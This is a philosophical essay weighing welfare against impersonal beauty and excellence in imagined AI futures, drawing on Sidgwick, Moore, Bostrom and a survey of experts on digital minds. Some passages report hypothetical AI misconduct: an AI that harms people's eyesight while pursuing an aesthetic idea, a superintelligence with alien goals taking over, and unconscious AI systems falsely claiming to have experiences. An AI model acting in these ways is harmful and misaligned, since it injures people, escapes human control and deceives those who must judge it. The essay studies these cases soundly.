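# Beauty and Impersonal Value in Judging AI Futures

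## What are aesthetic and impersonal judgements about an AI future?

Most comparisons of long-run futures with advanced artificial intelligence are about how well someone would fare in them, such as whether people survive and stay free, or whether the machines themselves suffer. But a person may also call one future better than another because it is more beautiful, varied or intricate, or richer in knowledge and art, even while conceding that nobody in it has a better life. Such a judgement is aesthetic if it is based on beauty or something close to it, and impersonal if the supposed value is not a benefit to anyone.

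Many judgements about an AI future are both aesthetic and impersonal, but some are only one of these. Someone who hopes for a beautiful future because its inhabitants will enjoy it is making an aesthetic judgement but not an impersonal one. Thinking that a complete physics would be good even if nobody benefited from it is an impersonal judgement, and it need not involve beauty.

An essay on the wiki of LJUDMILA, a digital-arts society in Ljubljana, describes a world without people in which AIs determine the course of the future. The author sets aside objections based on loyalty to our own species and asks whether a "cosmic observer" could still object because such a world would probably contain no art. Nobody in that world need miss the art, so any force the objection has does not come from someone's loss.

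### Four futures to compare

This section uses four invented futures as examples. In the *human* future, people go on living on Earth. In the *successor* future, a rich civilisation of conscious AIs exists and no humans remain. The *uniform* future contains vast numbers of identical, contented minds. The *empty* future contains intricate machines that experience nothing. We assume that people now alive are absent from the last three futures and meet the same fate in each.

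Each future gets two scores, one for total welfare (W) and one for excellence (E), which roughly means its knowledge, art, achievement and complexity. The scores are stipulated rather than measured.

| Future | W | E | Rank by total welfare | Rank by interests of people now alive | Rank by excellence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 60 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Successor | 600 | 90 | 2 | 2 (tie) | 1 (tie) |
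| Uniform | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 (tie) | 4 |
| Empty | 0 | 90 | 4 | 2 (tie) | 1 (tie) |

The uniform future has the most total welfare, the human future is best for people now alive, and the successor and empty futures tie for first on excellence.

The successor future scores higher than the human future on both total welfare and excellence, so someone who cares only about those two things has no reason to prefer the human future, however they weigh them. To prefer it, they must care specially about people who already exist, or about humanity as such. Choosing between the successor and uniform futures means weighing a 400-point difference in welfare against an 89-point difference in excellence, with no common unit. The empty future ties with the successor future only for someone who gives welfare no weight, since the two have the same excellence and the successor future also has 600 points of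 welfare from good lives.

### Welfare and welfarism

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the "for the one who lives it" part of this definition with a painting by Vermeer. The painting's serenity is a kind of goodness, but it is not good *for the painting*. Contemplating the serenity may be good for us, but that benefit is distinct from the serenity itself.

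Philosophers disagree about what welfare is, and where the line between W and E falls depends on which view is right. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Objective list theorists think that things such as knowledge or friendship can also make a life better for someone, apart from any pleasure they bring or desires they satisfy. Perfectionism, a branch of objective list theory, holds that these things are good for us because they perfect human nature, so it needs some adapting before anyone can apply it to an AI.

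If the AIs of the successor future understand the universe far better than we do, a hedonist would raise W only for the pleasure they take in that understanding. An objective list theorist may count the understanding itself as part of their welfare, in which case much of what looked like excellence belongs under W. To avoid double counting, E covers only the value that isn't already counted as welfare, whichever theory of welfare is used. The W scores also assume that an AI can have welfare and that the same scale fits AIs and humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being, the most common view is that a single account holds for every individual whose life can go well or badly, perhaps including AIs.

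Welfarism is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare in it. In his encyclopedia entry *Welfarism*, Bramble applies the view to "possible worlds" (complete histories of the universe) and draws two distinctions between versions of it.

*Pure* welfarists consider only how well off individuals are. *Impure* welfarists also consider other facts about individuals' welfare, such as what kinds of pleasure they feel, how evenly welfare is spread, or whether they deserve it. Someone can therefore object to a drab future and still be a welfarist. For example, an impure welfarist may rank the uniform future below the successor future because the contentment in it is of a poor kind, without appealing to impersonal excellence.

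Welfarists also disagree about whether it matters who is better off. *Wide* welfarists say that one world is better than another if those who live in it are better off, whoever they are. They still have to say what "better off" means when the worlds have populations of different sizes. If they go by the average, a world with one very happy person is better than a populous world whose people are very slightly less happy. If they go by the total, as the W scores do, a world with enough lives barely worth living is better than one with any number of excellent lives. *Narrow* welfarists say that one world is better than another only if someone who exists in both is better off in it. People now alive exist in all four histories, if only at the start, and they do best in the human future, so narrow welfarists rank it first. They have no basis for ranking the successor and uniform futures against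 each other, because no one who exists in both is better off in either.

None of these welfarists gives the empty future any credit for its 90.

### Value for its own sake, beauty and excellence

Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake and not for what it leads to. The usual way to find it is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the example of helping others. Helping them is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them. At some point the answer is that something just is good, and that thing has final value.

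"Good for its own sake" and "good, though not for anyone" are different ideas, since pleasure may be good for its own sake and also good for the person who has it. The same encyclopedia entry gives a clearer example, a healthy villain named John. His health is good for him, and not merely as a means to something else, yet one might deny that it is a good thing, or even call it a bad one. Impersonal value is therefore narrower than final value, because it covers only what would be good for its own sake without its goodness being a benefit to anyone.

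Philosophers often use the term "intrinsic value" here. *A Distinction in Value* (1999), by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, distinguishes intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties, from final value, which a thing has if it is valuable as an end. Suppose the AIs of the successor future keep an archive of human music. Someone may value the archive for its own sake partly because humans made the music, and may care much less about a perfect duplicate that arose by chance. The archive's value would then be final but not intrinsic, because who made the music is not an internal property of the recordings. G. E. Moore tested for value by considering whether a thing would be good if it existed entirely alone, and his test would miss this kind of value.

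Aesthetic value is the value things have in being beautiful, sublime, elegant or the like. Excellence is broader and includes knowledge, art, achievement and complexity, regarded as good beyond the pleasure they give. A sunset can be beautiful without being anyone's achievement, and an ugly proof can still be a great discovery, so a single E score combines things a careful judge would want to separate. In *Well-being and excellence*, Robert Adams observes that most contemporary ethical thought about what is good for its own sake concentrates on welfare, whereas his own theory gives excellence the primary place.

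Excellence on this reading has a precedent in the philosopher William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces in its entry on intrinsic value. The list includes knowledge, achievement, novelty, aesthetic experience and, as a separate item, beauty. But Frankena's wording is "beauty, harmony, proportion in objects contemplated". Someone who takes "objects contemplated" seriously could accept the list and still see no value in the empty future's beauty, because nobody there contemplates anything.

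### Two meanings of "impersonal"

The word "impersonal" has two established uses, and a lot of confusion comes from sliding between them.

In one sense of the term, impersonal value is value that does not consist in being good for anyone. For example, if a world contained only a superb painting, and the painting made that world good, the painting's value would be impersonal.

In the other use, "impersonal" describes a way of counting people. In a 1976 essay on population ethics, Derek Parfit reports Jan Narveson's claim that the utilitarian principle should take a "person-affecting" form, such as "It is better to do what affects people for the better", rather than an impersonal one, such as "We ought to increase happiness". Under the impersonal form, a new happy person adds to the total happiness. Whether adding that person counts as an improvement is much less clear under Narveson's form,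 because nobody is worse off if the person never exists. Writing about AI also uses the word this way. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) contrasts a person-affecting perspective, which focuses on existing people, with an "impersonal" one that includes all possible future generations.

The Narveson dispute is only about welfare, and so is one of Parfit's later cases. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, he supposes that we learn how to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. One can think this a disaster purely because of the good lives that nobody will get to live, without considering the art or science that would stop.

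It helps to reserve "impersonal value" for what is good but not good for anyone, and to call the other sense "the impartial perspective". Someone who claims that a world run by AI successors would be better "from an impersonal point of view" might mean that it would contain more welfare (600 points against 100) or more excellence (90 points against 60). A critic could object to the welfare claim that people who will never exist have no complaint, or to the excellence claim that art which benefits nobody gives nobody a reason. Neither objection affects the other claim. The uniform future is the best of the four from the impartial perspective if only welfare counts, but the worst in excellence.

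Accepting the impartial perspective does not commit anyone to believing in impersonal value, or vice versa. A classical utilitarian takes the impartial perspective but denies that there is any impersonal value. Someone else might hold that great art matters apart from its benefits, but see no reason to create extra happy people.

Aesthetic and impersonal judgements get confused partly because critics of utilitarianism argue that one leads to the other. In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Ralf Bader argues that impersonal utilitarians end up treating persons as "mere containers of impersonal good". He says they regret that some possible happiness lacks a person to have it, as if the happiness were valuable and the person only a means of holding it. If he is right, taking the impartial perspective means tacitly accepting a good that is not really good for anyone. A wide welfarist will reply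 that a new happy life counts precisely because it is good for whoever lives it. That seems to me an accurate description of what most wide welfarists believe, but it assumes that existence can be good for a person, which philosophers dispute.

### Enjoying beauty, wanting it, and thinking it good in itself

Beauty can count in an assessment of the future as a source of enjoyment, as something people want, or as good in itself. Welfarists can accept the first two but have to reject the third.

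The least contentious reading treats beauty as enjoyment. In *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, Servaas van der Berg surveys the view that aesthetic value reduces to the value of aesthetic pleasure or experience. He calls it the dominant view, though much recent criticism has put it in doubt. If it is correct, the beauty of the successor future matters because the AIs there experience it, and a hedonist about welfare has already counted that experience in W. The empty future is harder for this view to handle. A defender can say that a thing's aesthetic value depends on the experience it *would* give, so a canyon nobody ever visits keeps its beauty, and the machines might keep theirs too. But then it is hard to see what that beauty is worth if no one will ever experience it.

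Wanting beauty is different from enjoying it. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they like without their noticing they are plugged in, illustrates the difference. Someone who wants to write a great novel and plugs in gets the pleasure of writing one but doesn't write it. Similarly, someone who wants real forests to survive may enjoy a flawless simulation, but it doesn't fulfill that wish. Desire theorists count the unfulfilled wish as a loss to the person regardless of how they feel, so on this view beauty can matter to welfare beyond the pleasure it gives.

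Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, treats beauty mainly as one of the things people value. The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to act in keeping with human values. Writers on it usually have moral values in mind, such as human life and well-being, but Helliwell points out that their solutions target human values in general, which include art and beauty. An AI could therefore be misaligned with people's aesthetic values as well as their moral ones.

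Helliwell gives examples in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *The Art of Misalignment*. Some image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape. Such a system might infer from people's love of landscape paintings that they love green, and so produce a great deal of it. It might also have a different threshold for boredom from ours, and so produce nearly the same picture over and over, treating each tiny change as worthwhile. (A system with that threshold might find nothing missing from the uniform future.) Helliwell claims only that these problems aren't trivial, not that they are as serious as the risk that AI kills everyone.

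She also argues, more surprisingly, that we should not want full aesthetic alignment. She agrees with Martin Peterson's "moderate" thesis that AI should align with some human values, but not with every preference all the time. Most of Van Gogh's contemporaries did not care for his paintings, so an AI that gave them exactly what they liked would not have produced anything similar. But she also wants limits on AI artists' freedom. In one of her thought experiments, an AI learns that people enjoy eating in the dark because it sharpens their other senses, and it creatively extends the idea by permanently damaging their eyesight.

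The Van Gogh case can be explained by what people want, since later viewers came to love the paintings and one may count their preferences along with the earlier ones. But it is natural to say the first viewers were mistaken, which suggests that the paintings had value whether or not anyone liked them. When the interviewers raise a similar point, Helliwell leaves open whether aesthetic values already exist for us to discover or new ones can come into being. Her conclusion doesn't depend on the answer, since an AI that reads our present preferences would miss the value either way.

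Another question is whose preferences should count. *Position* (2025), a paper against universal aesthetic alignment in image generators, argues that a single standard of taste narrows artistic expression. It cites research on how much people's tastes differ, and early machine-made images, such as DeepDream's, that were surreal and unsettling. A welfarist can agree with all of this, because people who want strange pictures and get only pretty ones have lost something they wanted.

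The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being challenges desire theories with Aristotle's point that we want things because we think they are good, not the other way around. If so, a person who says they want a beautiful future is often expressing the stronger belief that beauty is good in itself. A welfarist can give weight to the desire without sharing the belief.

If beauty is good in itself, it makes an outcome better even when it adds to nobody's enjoyment and fulfils nobody's desire. Bramble quotes Simon Keller's warning that this view may imply that some individuals should be made worse off to uphold a value that is "of no good to anyone". Valuing enjoyment or the fulfilment of desires never has this implication, because each is good for someone.

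The uniform future shows the difference. Its minds are contented, so a lack of variety does not reduce their enjoyment, and we can stipulate that they do not want variety either. People alive today may want the future to be varied, and a desire theorist might count that wish against the uniform future even after they are dead, but a few billion disappointed wishes matter little next to vast numbers of contented minds. Anyone who still thinks the uniform future is much worse than the successor one, for reasons other than the quality of the contentment, is probably assuming that variety or excellence is good in itself.

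### Elegant futures and elegant theories

Calling a future "elegant" is quite different from calling a theory about futures "elegant", because beauty in a future is supposed to be a reason to want it, while simplicity in a theory is at most a reason to believe it.

Welfarism is an elegant theory. Pleasure, health and prosperity all seem good chiefly because they make lives go better, so one hypothesis explains all three, and Bramble credits the view with a "unity that gives it great explanatory force". But its simplest version, which only adds up welfare, ranks the uniform future first, and that is the least beautiful of the four. Frankena's list of goods is long and untidy by comparison, and someone who used it would probably find far more to admire in the successor future. A taste for simple theories can thus conflict with a taste for rich worlds, and anyone attracted to a future with one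 simple design repeated everywhere should check whether they like the future itself or only how easy it is to describe.

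## Can a future be good if nothing in it is conscious?

Welfarists give the empty future no credit for its 90 points of excellence, because its machines experience nothing and nobody benefits from what they do. A simpler version of the dispute, more than a century old, is about whether a beautiful landscape is worth having if nobody will ever see it. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it was not. G. E. Moore disagreed in 1903 but had largely come to accept Sidgwick's view by 1912.

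### Sidgwick on beauty that nobody can see

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick considers the lasting things, other than human qualities, that people commonly call good. He finds none that still seem good to him "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". His main example is beauty: people call scenery good because it is beautiful, but he says no one would think it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings".

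Sidgwick says that people who call beauty objective usually mean only that some standard of beauty is valid for all minds. Such a standard might not apply to anything in a world without minds, so objectivity in this sense doesn't show that beauty can exist without an observer.

Sidgwick concedes that people can and do treat beauty and knowledge as ultimate ends. An artist may spend a lifetime making beautiful things without thinking about who will look at them, and a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about whether any particular person has it. But Sidgwick expects that once people see the alternatives clearly, they will generally agree that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only so far as they add to happiness or to the perfection of human life. He gives no other support for this view in the passage.

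Sidgwick requires only that contemplation be *possible*, so a canyon that somebody might visit one day could still be worth producing. He also wavers between requiring a human observer and allowing any mind. His official conclusion mentions only human existence, and he leaves out our influence on "extra-human intelligences" because nobody could yet discuss it scientifically. That reason would no longer apply if there were conscious AIs, and it is hard to see why their contemplation of a canyon should count for less than ours. His argument about beauty is therefore an objection to a future without conscious beings, but not to one in which conscious AIs succeed us.

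### Moore's two worlds

Moore quotes this passage in "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), and answers that he does think it rational to aim at beauty nobody will see. He asks the reader to imagine a world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars combined so that nothing jars, and then the ugliest world possible, a single heap of filth without one redeeming feature. He stipulates that no human being has ever lived in either world or could ever see it. Moore suggests that it is still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that it would be right to do what we could to produce it rather than the ugly one.

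Sidgwick's principle is universal, so Moore can refute it with a single imaginable case in which beauty is better than ugliness even though it affects nobody's feelings. Moore admits that his example is extreme and that we are very unlikely ever to face such a choice. Real choices affect conscious beings, and he thinks some of these effects always matter more than mere beauty. But he holds that if nothing better were attainable, we would have a positive duty to make the world more beautiful.

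A reader can agree with Moore that the beautiful world is better than the heap of filth without agreeing that the beautiful world is good. If the beautiful world is worth 0 and the filth is worth −5, the beautiful world is better only because it lacks something bad. To show that unseen beauty has positive value, Moore needs to compare the beautiful world with a universe containing nothing, or perhaps nothing but dull gravel. He does draw the stronger conclusion that the mere existence of beauty adds to the goodness of the whole, but some people who would choose the beautiful world over the filth may well hesitate to choose it over nothing. Similarly, someone can prefer elegant machines to hideous ones in a future without consciousness and still not think the elegant ones are worth building.

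### The method of isolation

Moore compares the two worlds using what he calls the method of isolation, which he sets out more fully in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia*. The method goes roughly as follows.

1. Pick out the thing whose value is in question, and set aside its causes, its effects and everything around it.
2. Suppose that it exists absolutely alone, as the entire contents of a universe.
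3. Judge whether the existence of that universe would be good.
4. To compare two things, put each in its own universe and judge which universe is better.
5. Judge any larger whole separately, without assuming that its value is the sum of the values of its parts.

Moore wants to guard against mistaking a means for an end. Freedom, for example, may be necessary for almost anything good in this world, but he thinks it has no value when we imagine it alone. He also wants to guard against a subtler error people tend to make, which is to infer that if one part of a valuable whole is worthless by itself, all the value must lie in the other parts.

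Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, explains why Moore tested a thing's intrinsic value by imagining it in isolation. Moore believed that this value can depend only on the thing's intrinsic properties, and imagining it alone in the universe removes any relations that might distort the judgement. He did not state this belief outright until 1922, and other philosophers of the period rejected it.

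Much of what sounds impressive in the empty future fails the test. A power grid is a means, and with nobody to supply, it can only serve more machinery. The physics in that future does little better. Sidgwick thought that knowledge can exist only in minds, and Moore thought that it has little or no value by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore also saw no intrinsic value in achievement. That leaves the beauty of the machines, if they are beautiful, so even Moore in 1903 would have accepted only a small part of the 90 points.

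### Is the person imagining the world already looking at it?

One objection is that nobody can follow Moore's instructions. Imagining the beautiful world means picturing its mountains as they would look from somewhere, so there is always at least one spectator, the person imagining it.

The reply is that this spectator isn't in the world Moore asks us to judge. People can picture the Earth before there was life on it without supposing that anyone was there to see it. Similarly, someone writing a will can think about what should happen after their death without supposing that they will be alive then. So Moore can ask us to imagine a world with no one in it without contradiction.

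But the reply doesn't answer a more modest version of the objection. Most people enjoy picturing mountains and sunsets and feel disgust when they picture the heap, which Moore tells them to fill with whatever disgusts them most. These reactions may produce the preference even in someone who sincerely tries to judge only the worlds themselves. One check is to change the example so that picturing it gives no pleasure. Suppose the first world's beauty lies in patterns of radio waves, and a reader has to trust a mathematician that they are beautiful. If the preference fades, it probably came largely from imagining the view.

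A future with nothing conscious in it is more like radio waves than sunsets, because hardly anyone could picture its machinery well enough to enjoy it. People who feel drawn to it may be picturing something else, such as a glittering city at night.

### Organic unities and Moore's retreat

Moore's considered view in *Principia* is much closer to Sidgwick's than the two worlds suggest. He writes in the chapter "The Ideal" that by far the most valuable things we know are certain states of consciousness, above all personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. He still thinks the mere existence of beauty has some value, but he now calls that value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty, and says Sidgwick was right to that extent.

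An organic unity is a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. In Hurka's example, two things are worth 5 each on their own but 15 together. Moore holds that each part keeps its value of 5 and that the extra 5 belongs to the combination. Another view is that one part's value rises from 5 to 10 when it joins the other, but Moore's belief about intrinsic properties rules this out.

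The Stanford Encyclopedia expresses the aesthetic case as a sum, *a* + *b* + *c*. Here *a* is the value of admiring contemplation considered apart from whether its object exists, *b* is the value of the beautiful object's existence, and *c* is the additional value of the whole when someone admires beauty that really exists. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 10, *b* is 0.1 and *c* is 20. A real landscape with someone admiring it is then worth 30.1, while the landscape alone is worth 0.1. Admiring an illusory landscape is worth at most 10, and probably less, because Moore thinks that a false belief makes the experience worse.

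So the landscape makes a large difference when somebody is looking at it and almost none otherwise. Moore supports the first claim with another case. He imagines someone who spends eternity contemplating perfect scenery and the company of admirable people, all of it unreal. He judges a universe containing only this person to be greatly inferior to one where the scenery and the people exist. Part of the loss is the missing people, who would be valuable in themselves, but he thinks the person's false belief also makes the universe worse. In the successor future, conscious AIs who admire real forests would therefore be better off, in Moore's terms, than AIs deceived by a simulation. AIs who knew their forests were simulated would come in between.

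Consciousness alone is not enough either. Moore says that the emotion proper to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would be worth very little without awareness of the notes and the relations between them. Hearing those relations without feeling anything also has little or no value. A future full of AIs that consciously registered every detail of their world but were indifferent to all of it would hardly be better than one with no conscious beings.

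Moore's suggested definition of the beautiful as "that of which the admiring contemplation is good in itself" further distances him from his two-worlds argument. Calling an unseen mountain beautiful then means that it would be good for someone to admire it, which doesn't imply that the mountain is good when no one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the definition is close to a tautology, since it turns "it is good to contemplate beauty" into "it is good to contemplate what it is good to contemplate".

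The claim about the two worlds was among the most contested in the book in the years after it appeared, and Moore later backed away from it. At the end of *Ethics* (1912), he writes that nothing seems able to be intrinsically good unless it contains both feeling and some other form of consciousness, and that nothing seems able to be intrinsically bad without feeling. These remarks imply that the beautiful world and the heap of filth both have zero intrinsic value. He gives no new argument for them, so they show that the best-known defender of unseen beauty lost confidence in the claim, but are little evidence of whether he was right to.

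Moore required consciousness for value but was not a welfarist. Sidgwick had argued, roughly, that beauty and knowledge seem worthless apart from the consciousness that accompanies them, so only happiness can be good in the end. Moore objects in *Hedonism* that Sidgwick overlooks organic unities. A good state of affairs can be worth more than the pleasure in it, even if everything else in it would be worth nothing alone. Pleasure, or consciousness of some kind, might be necessary for anything to be good without being the only thing that makes it good.

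Someone can therefore assign no value to the empty future and still prefer the successor future to the uniform one for its excellence. But they have to say how much consciousness is needed for excellence to count. If a single conscious being anywhere is enough, then adding one dimly aware onlooker to the empty future would make all 90 points count. It seems more sensible to count only the excellence that somebody appreciates, which is close to Moore's view of beauty. The onlooker would then add about as much value as it can appreciate.

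### Cochrane's defence of the whole world

Moore gave up the view that unseen beauty has value, but other philosophers have since defended aesthetic value more boldly. In *The Aesthetic Value of the World*, Cochrane (2021) argues for Aestheticism, the view that everything in the world is aesthetically valuable, although the world is "fairly wretched in other respects". He counts the sublime, the dramatic, the tragic and the comic as aesthetic values alongside beauty, so he isn't claiming that everything is beautiful. He thinks these further values together cover even the rotting and polluted parts of the world.

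Cochrane analyses aesthetic value as "objectified final value", meaning final value that we locate in the thing itself. He thinks aesthetic values are "distal versions" of practical ones. Beauty, for example, is linked to our drive for knowledge, and we can enjoy how a thing fits together even when that knowledge is of no use to us. The intensity of the value depends on a tension between a psychological reward and an accompanying challenge. He therefore concludes that we need a realist account of aesthetic value, focused on objects rather than experiences.

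Value located in an object need not disappear along with the last observer, but Cochrane explains each aesthetic value through the psychological processes that let us experience it. He also says we need to find value in the world partly because it consoles us when our lives are going badly, and an empty future would contain no one who needs consoling. In *Attuned to the aesthetic*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, he says he is asking only what we value or should value, not whether value is purely up to us. His account gives people alive now a reason to admire an uninhabited world, but it doesn't settle whether that world would be good if there had never been anyone to admire it.

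Aestheticism may also attribute value too widely to help defend an empty future. If everything has aesthetic value, Moore's heap of filth has some, and so does a dead galaxy, which many people would find sublime. A defender of the empty future would have to show that its machines are worth much more than the rock and gas they replaced. Cochrane also doesn't say that beauty always comes first. He writes on his website, in *Aesthetic Value*, that he doesn't fully endorse the title an editor gave the essay and would have preferred "When aesthetic value has priority".

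### A Disneyland with no children

The best-known description of an empty future is Bostrom's "Disneyland with no children", from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a technologically advanced society with many complex structures, some "far more intricate and intelligent than anything that exists on the planet today", but no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally.

A welfarist who adds up welfare gets zero for such a society, because it contains nobody whose welfare could be counted. (A welfarist who takes the average gets no answer, since the calculation divides zero by zero.) A future in which conscious machines mostly suffer would score below zero, so welfarists should prefer the Disneyland to that.

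A future without consciousness might be judged differently if welfare does not require consciousness. A desire theorist might say that an unconscious machine has aims, and that its life goes well when it achieves them. Bostrom rules this out by stipulating that nobody in his society has welfare that matters. But on this kind of desire theory, unconscious machines in a real future might have such welfare, so that future might not be a "Disneyland without children".

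On Moore's 1903 view, the value of Bostrom's society without consciousness would depend on whether it is beautiful. Bostrom describes it as intricate and intelligent, which doesn't make it beautiful. Its "economic miracles" are means with nobody to benefit, so they fail Moore's isolation test. Any beauty it had would give it a very small positive value on his 1903 view and none on his 1912 view.

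The example's name probably makes it more persuasive. People build theme parks for children, so a park without any has failed at its purpose. A coral reef that no diver has ever visited doesn't sound pointless in the same way, because it was never for visitors. Trying the example again with something like the reef, but without fish, could help people work out what they think of unconscious futures.

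### How likely is a future without consciousness?

Moore thought it almost impossible that anyone would ever have to choose between his two worlds. AI makes a version of that choice more likely, since machines might one day run a civilisation without experiencing anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a future like this is likely if a superintelligence takes over. They make the case in *Losing the Future*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from the claim that good decisions don't require feelings. The chess computer Deep Blue chose moves by estimating its probability of winning, and replacing that estimate with pleasure and pain would not have made it more efficient. If the most efficient minds don't use pleasure and pain, Yudkowsky and Soares see little reason to expect them to share more complicated features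 of human minds, such as consciousness.

They then argue that if consciousness weren't useful, it would last only if something wanted it. They know of no reason why gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train current AI systems, should reliably produce that desire. An AI that began without consciousness would probably have no reason to acquire it, and one that began with it might remove it. Even if the deepest kinds of thinking were conscious, an AI with strange and simple goals would not need deep thinking in most of the matter it controlled. They put the chance that a superintelligence ends up caring about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it cares about happy consciousness lower still. They call the claim about efficiency a guess.

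The weakest step is the one from pleasure and pain to consciousness in general. Deep Blue played excellent chess without feeling anything, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they cannot answer with confidence whether a system could do science and politics, and reflect on its own reasoning, without being conscious. The argument also covers only futures in which AIs with alien goals are in charge. If humans stay in control, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that we would choose a future with conscious and happy people in it.

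Their prediction also weakens the hope that an unconscious future would at least be magnificent. The text opens with the claim that such a future is unlikely to contain beauty or wonder, and one of its examples is an AI that maximises the number of tiny titanium cubes. Some engineering and physics would survive because they are useful, but variety and art would survive only if the AI happened to want them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the most likely empty future therefore has a W of 0 and an E far below 90.

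The best available evidence about what experts expect comes from Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked only about digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. These were the median answers:

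| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create them at some point | 73% |
| They will exist by 2030 | 20% |
| They will exist by 2040 | 40% |
| They will exist by 2050 | 50% |
| They will exist by 2100 | 65% |

Participants who thought digital minds possible mostly argued that consciousness depends on how a system functions, not on what it is made of. One of their arguments was to imagine replacing the parts of a brain one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. If only biology could be conscious, experience would have to disappear somewhere along the way while thought and behaviour carried on as before, which seems hard to believe. Sceptics replied that experience might still need a biological basis, or that some theory nobody has thought of yet will rule digital minds out.

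Respondents disagreed more than the overall medians show. For 2040, the digital minds specialists gave a median of 50.5% and the professional forecasters 15%, although there were only seven forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. But they also report that in a larger 2025 survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, AI researchers and the American public gave 2050 as the year by which AI with subjective experience is as likely as not. That agrees with the table, so the bias may not have moved the 2050 figure much.

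The survey's 73% estimate is for whether digital minds will ever arrive, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue about whether consciousness will last. The remaining 27% is therefore not the chance of a Disneyland, since it includes futures where humans flourish with unconscious tools and futures where a catastrophe ends AI development. A Disneyland could also come after digital minds arrive. Someone might create one in 2045, and a later AI might still fill the galaxy with unconscious machinery. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants did address whether consciousness would last. Some suggested that AIs might create conscious minds out of curiosity even after humans had lost control, while others thought that a superintelligence might have no reason to.

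Whether the first powerful AIs are conscious may matter less than what they are trying to do. Unconscious AIs that reliably did what people wanted could help fill the future with conscious lives, while conscious AIs that cared only about titanium cubes could leave it empty. The survey's median participant gave only a 27.5% chance that digital minds would arrive before AGI, which the survey defined as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Many participants therefore take seriously the possibility of a period in which machines can do nearly all the world's work but feel nothing.

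More conscious machines would not necessarily make the future better. The participants did not agree on whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, though they leaned slightly towards positive. They mentioned that digital minds might be deliberately designed for well-being, but also that they might be mistreated or suffer during training. Most participants doubted that a computer system could have welfare without experience, but Caviola and Saad think the participants may have overlooked some of the arguments that it could.

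It might also be hard to tell which kind of future had arrived. The successor and empty futures have the same score for excellence, so their cities and libraries could look alike. Asking the inhabitants might not help, because unconscious AI systems could claim to have experiences. The participants expected only a minority of such systems to make this false claim systematically, but Caviola and Saad point out that, with enough AI systems, even a small percentage would be a very large number.

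## Can something be good without being good for anyone, or is that only taste?

Sidgwick and Moore disagreed about which things are good, but both assumed that it makes sense to ask whether a whole world is good. Some later philosophers deny this, or think the answer could never give anyone a reason to act. If they are right, the successor future's 89-point lead in excellence over the uniform future is no reason to prefer it. A more familiar worry is that people who call a whole world good are only reporting their tastes.

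### Geach and Foot on good events and good states of affairs

Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, distinguishes two kinds of adjective. "Red" is predicative because "this is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red". "Big" is attributive because "this is a big flea" doesn't split in the same way, since a big flea is not a big animal. Geach thinks "good" works like "big". If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, you can combine the two reports to learn that it is a red car. You can't learn that it is a good car by combining separate reports that it is good and that it is a car, because there is no standard of goodness until the noun supplies one.

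On Geach's view, nothing is just good, and nouns like "thing" and "event" are too empty to supply a standard. His example is the murder of Caesar. It was bad for Caesar as a living organism but good for him as someone who wanted people to worship him as a god, and the murderers acted well or badly in killing him. But Geach says it would be senseless to ask whether the murder was a good or bad *event*.

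"The successor future would be good" looks just as senseless if "future", like "event", supplies no standard of goodness. But Geach says in a footnote that we should expect a good Creator to make "a good world". He doesn't say what standard "world" supplies. If it supplies one, "future" presumably does too, and people can argue about whether beauty is part of that standard.

Welfarists also gain little from Geach's argument, because when they say that an outcome with more welfare is better, they don't mean that it is a better specimen of some kind. Hurka (2020), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, points out that Geach was not defending the idea of "good for". Anyone who uses Geach's argument to dismiss the successor future's 90 points of excellence should also dismiss the claim that 1,000 points of welfare make the uniform future better.

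Ordinary speech also counts against Geach, because people often say "It's good that" something happened. Rowland (2016), in *Reasons as the Unity among the Varieties of Goodness*, gives the example of the Nazis losing the war. Someone who calls this good seems to mean more than that it was good for a lot of people, and they certainly don't mean that it was a good example of a defeat.

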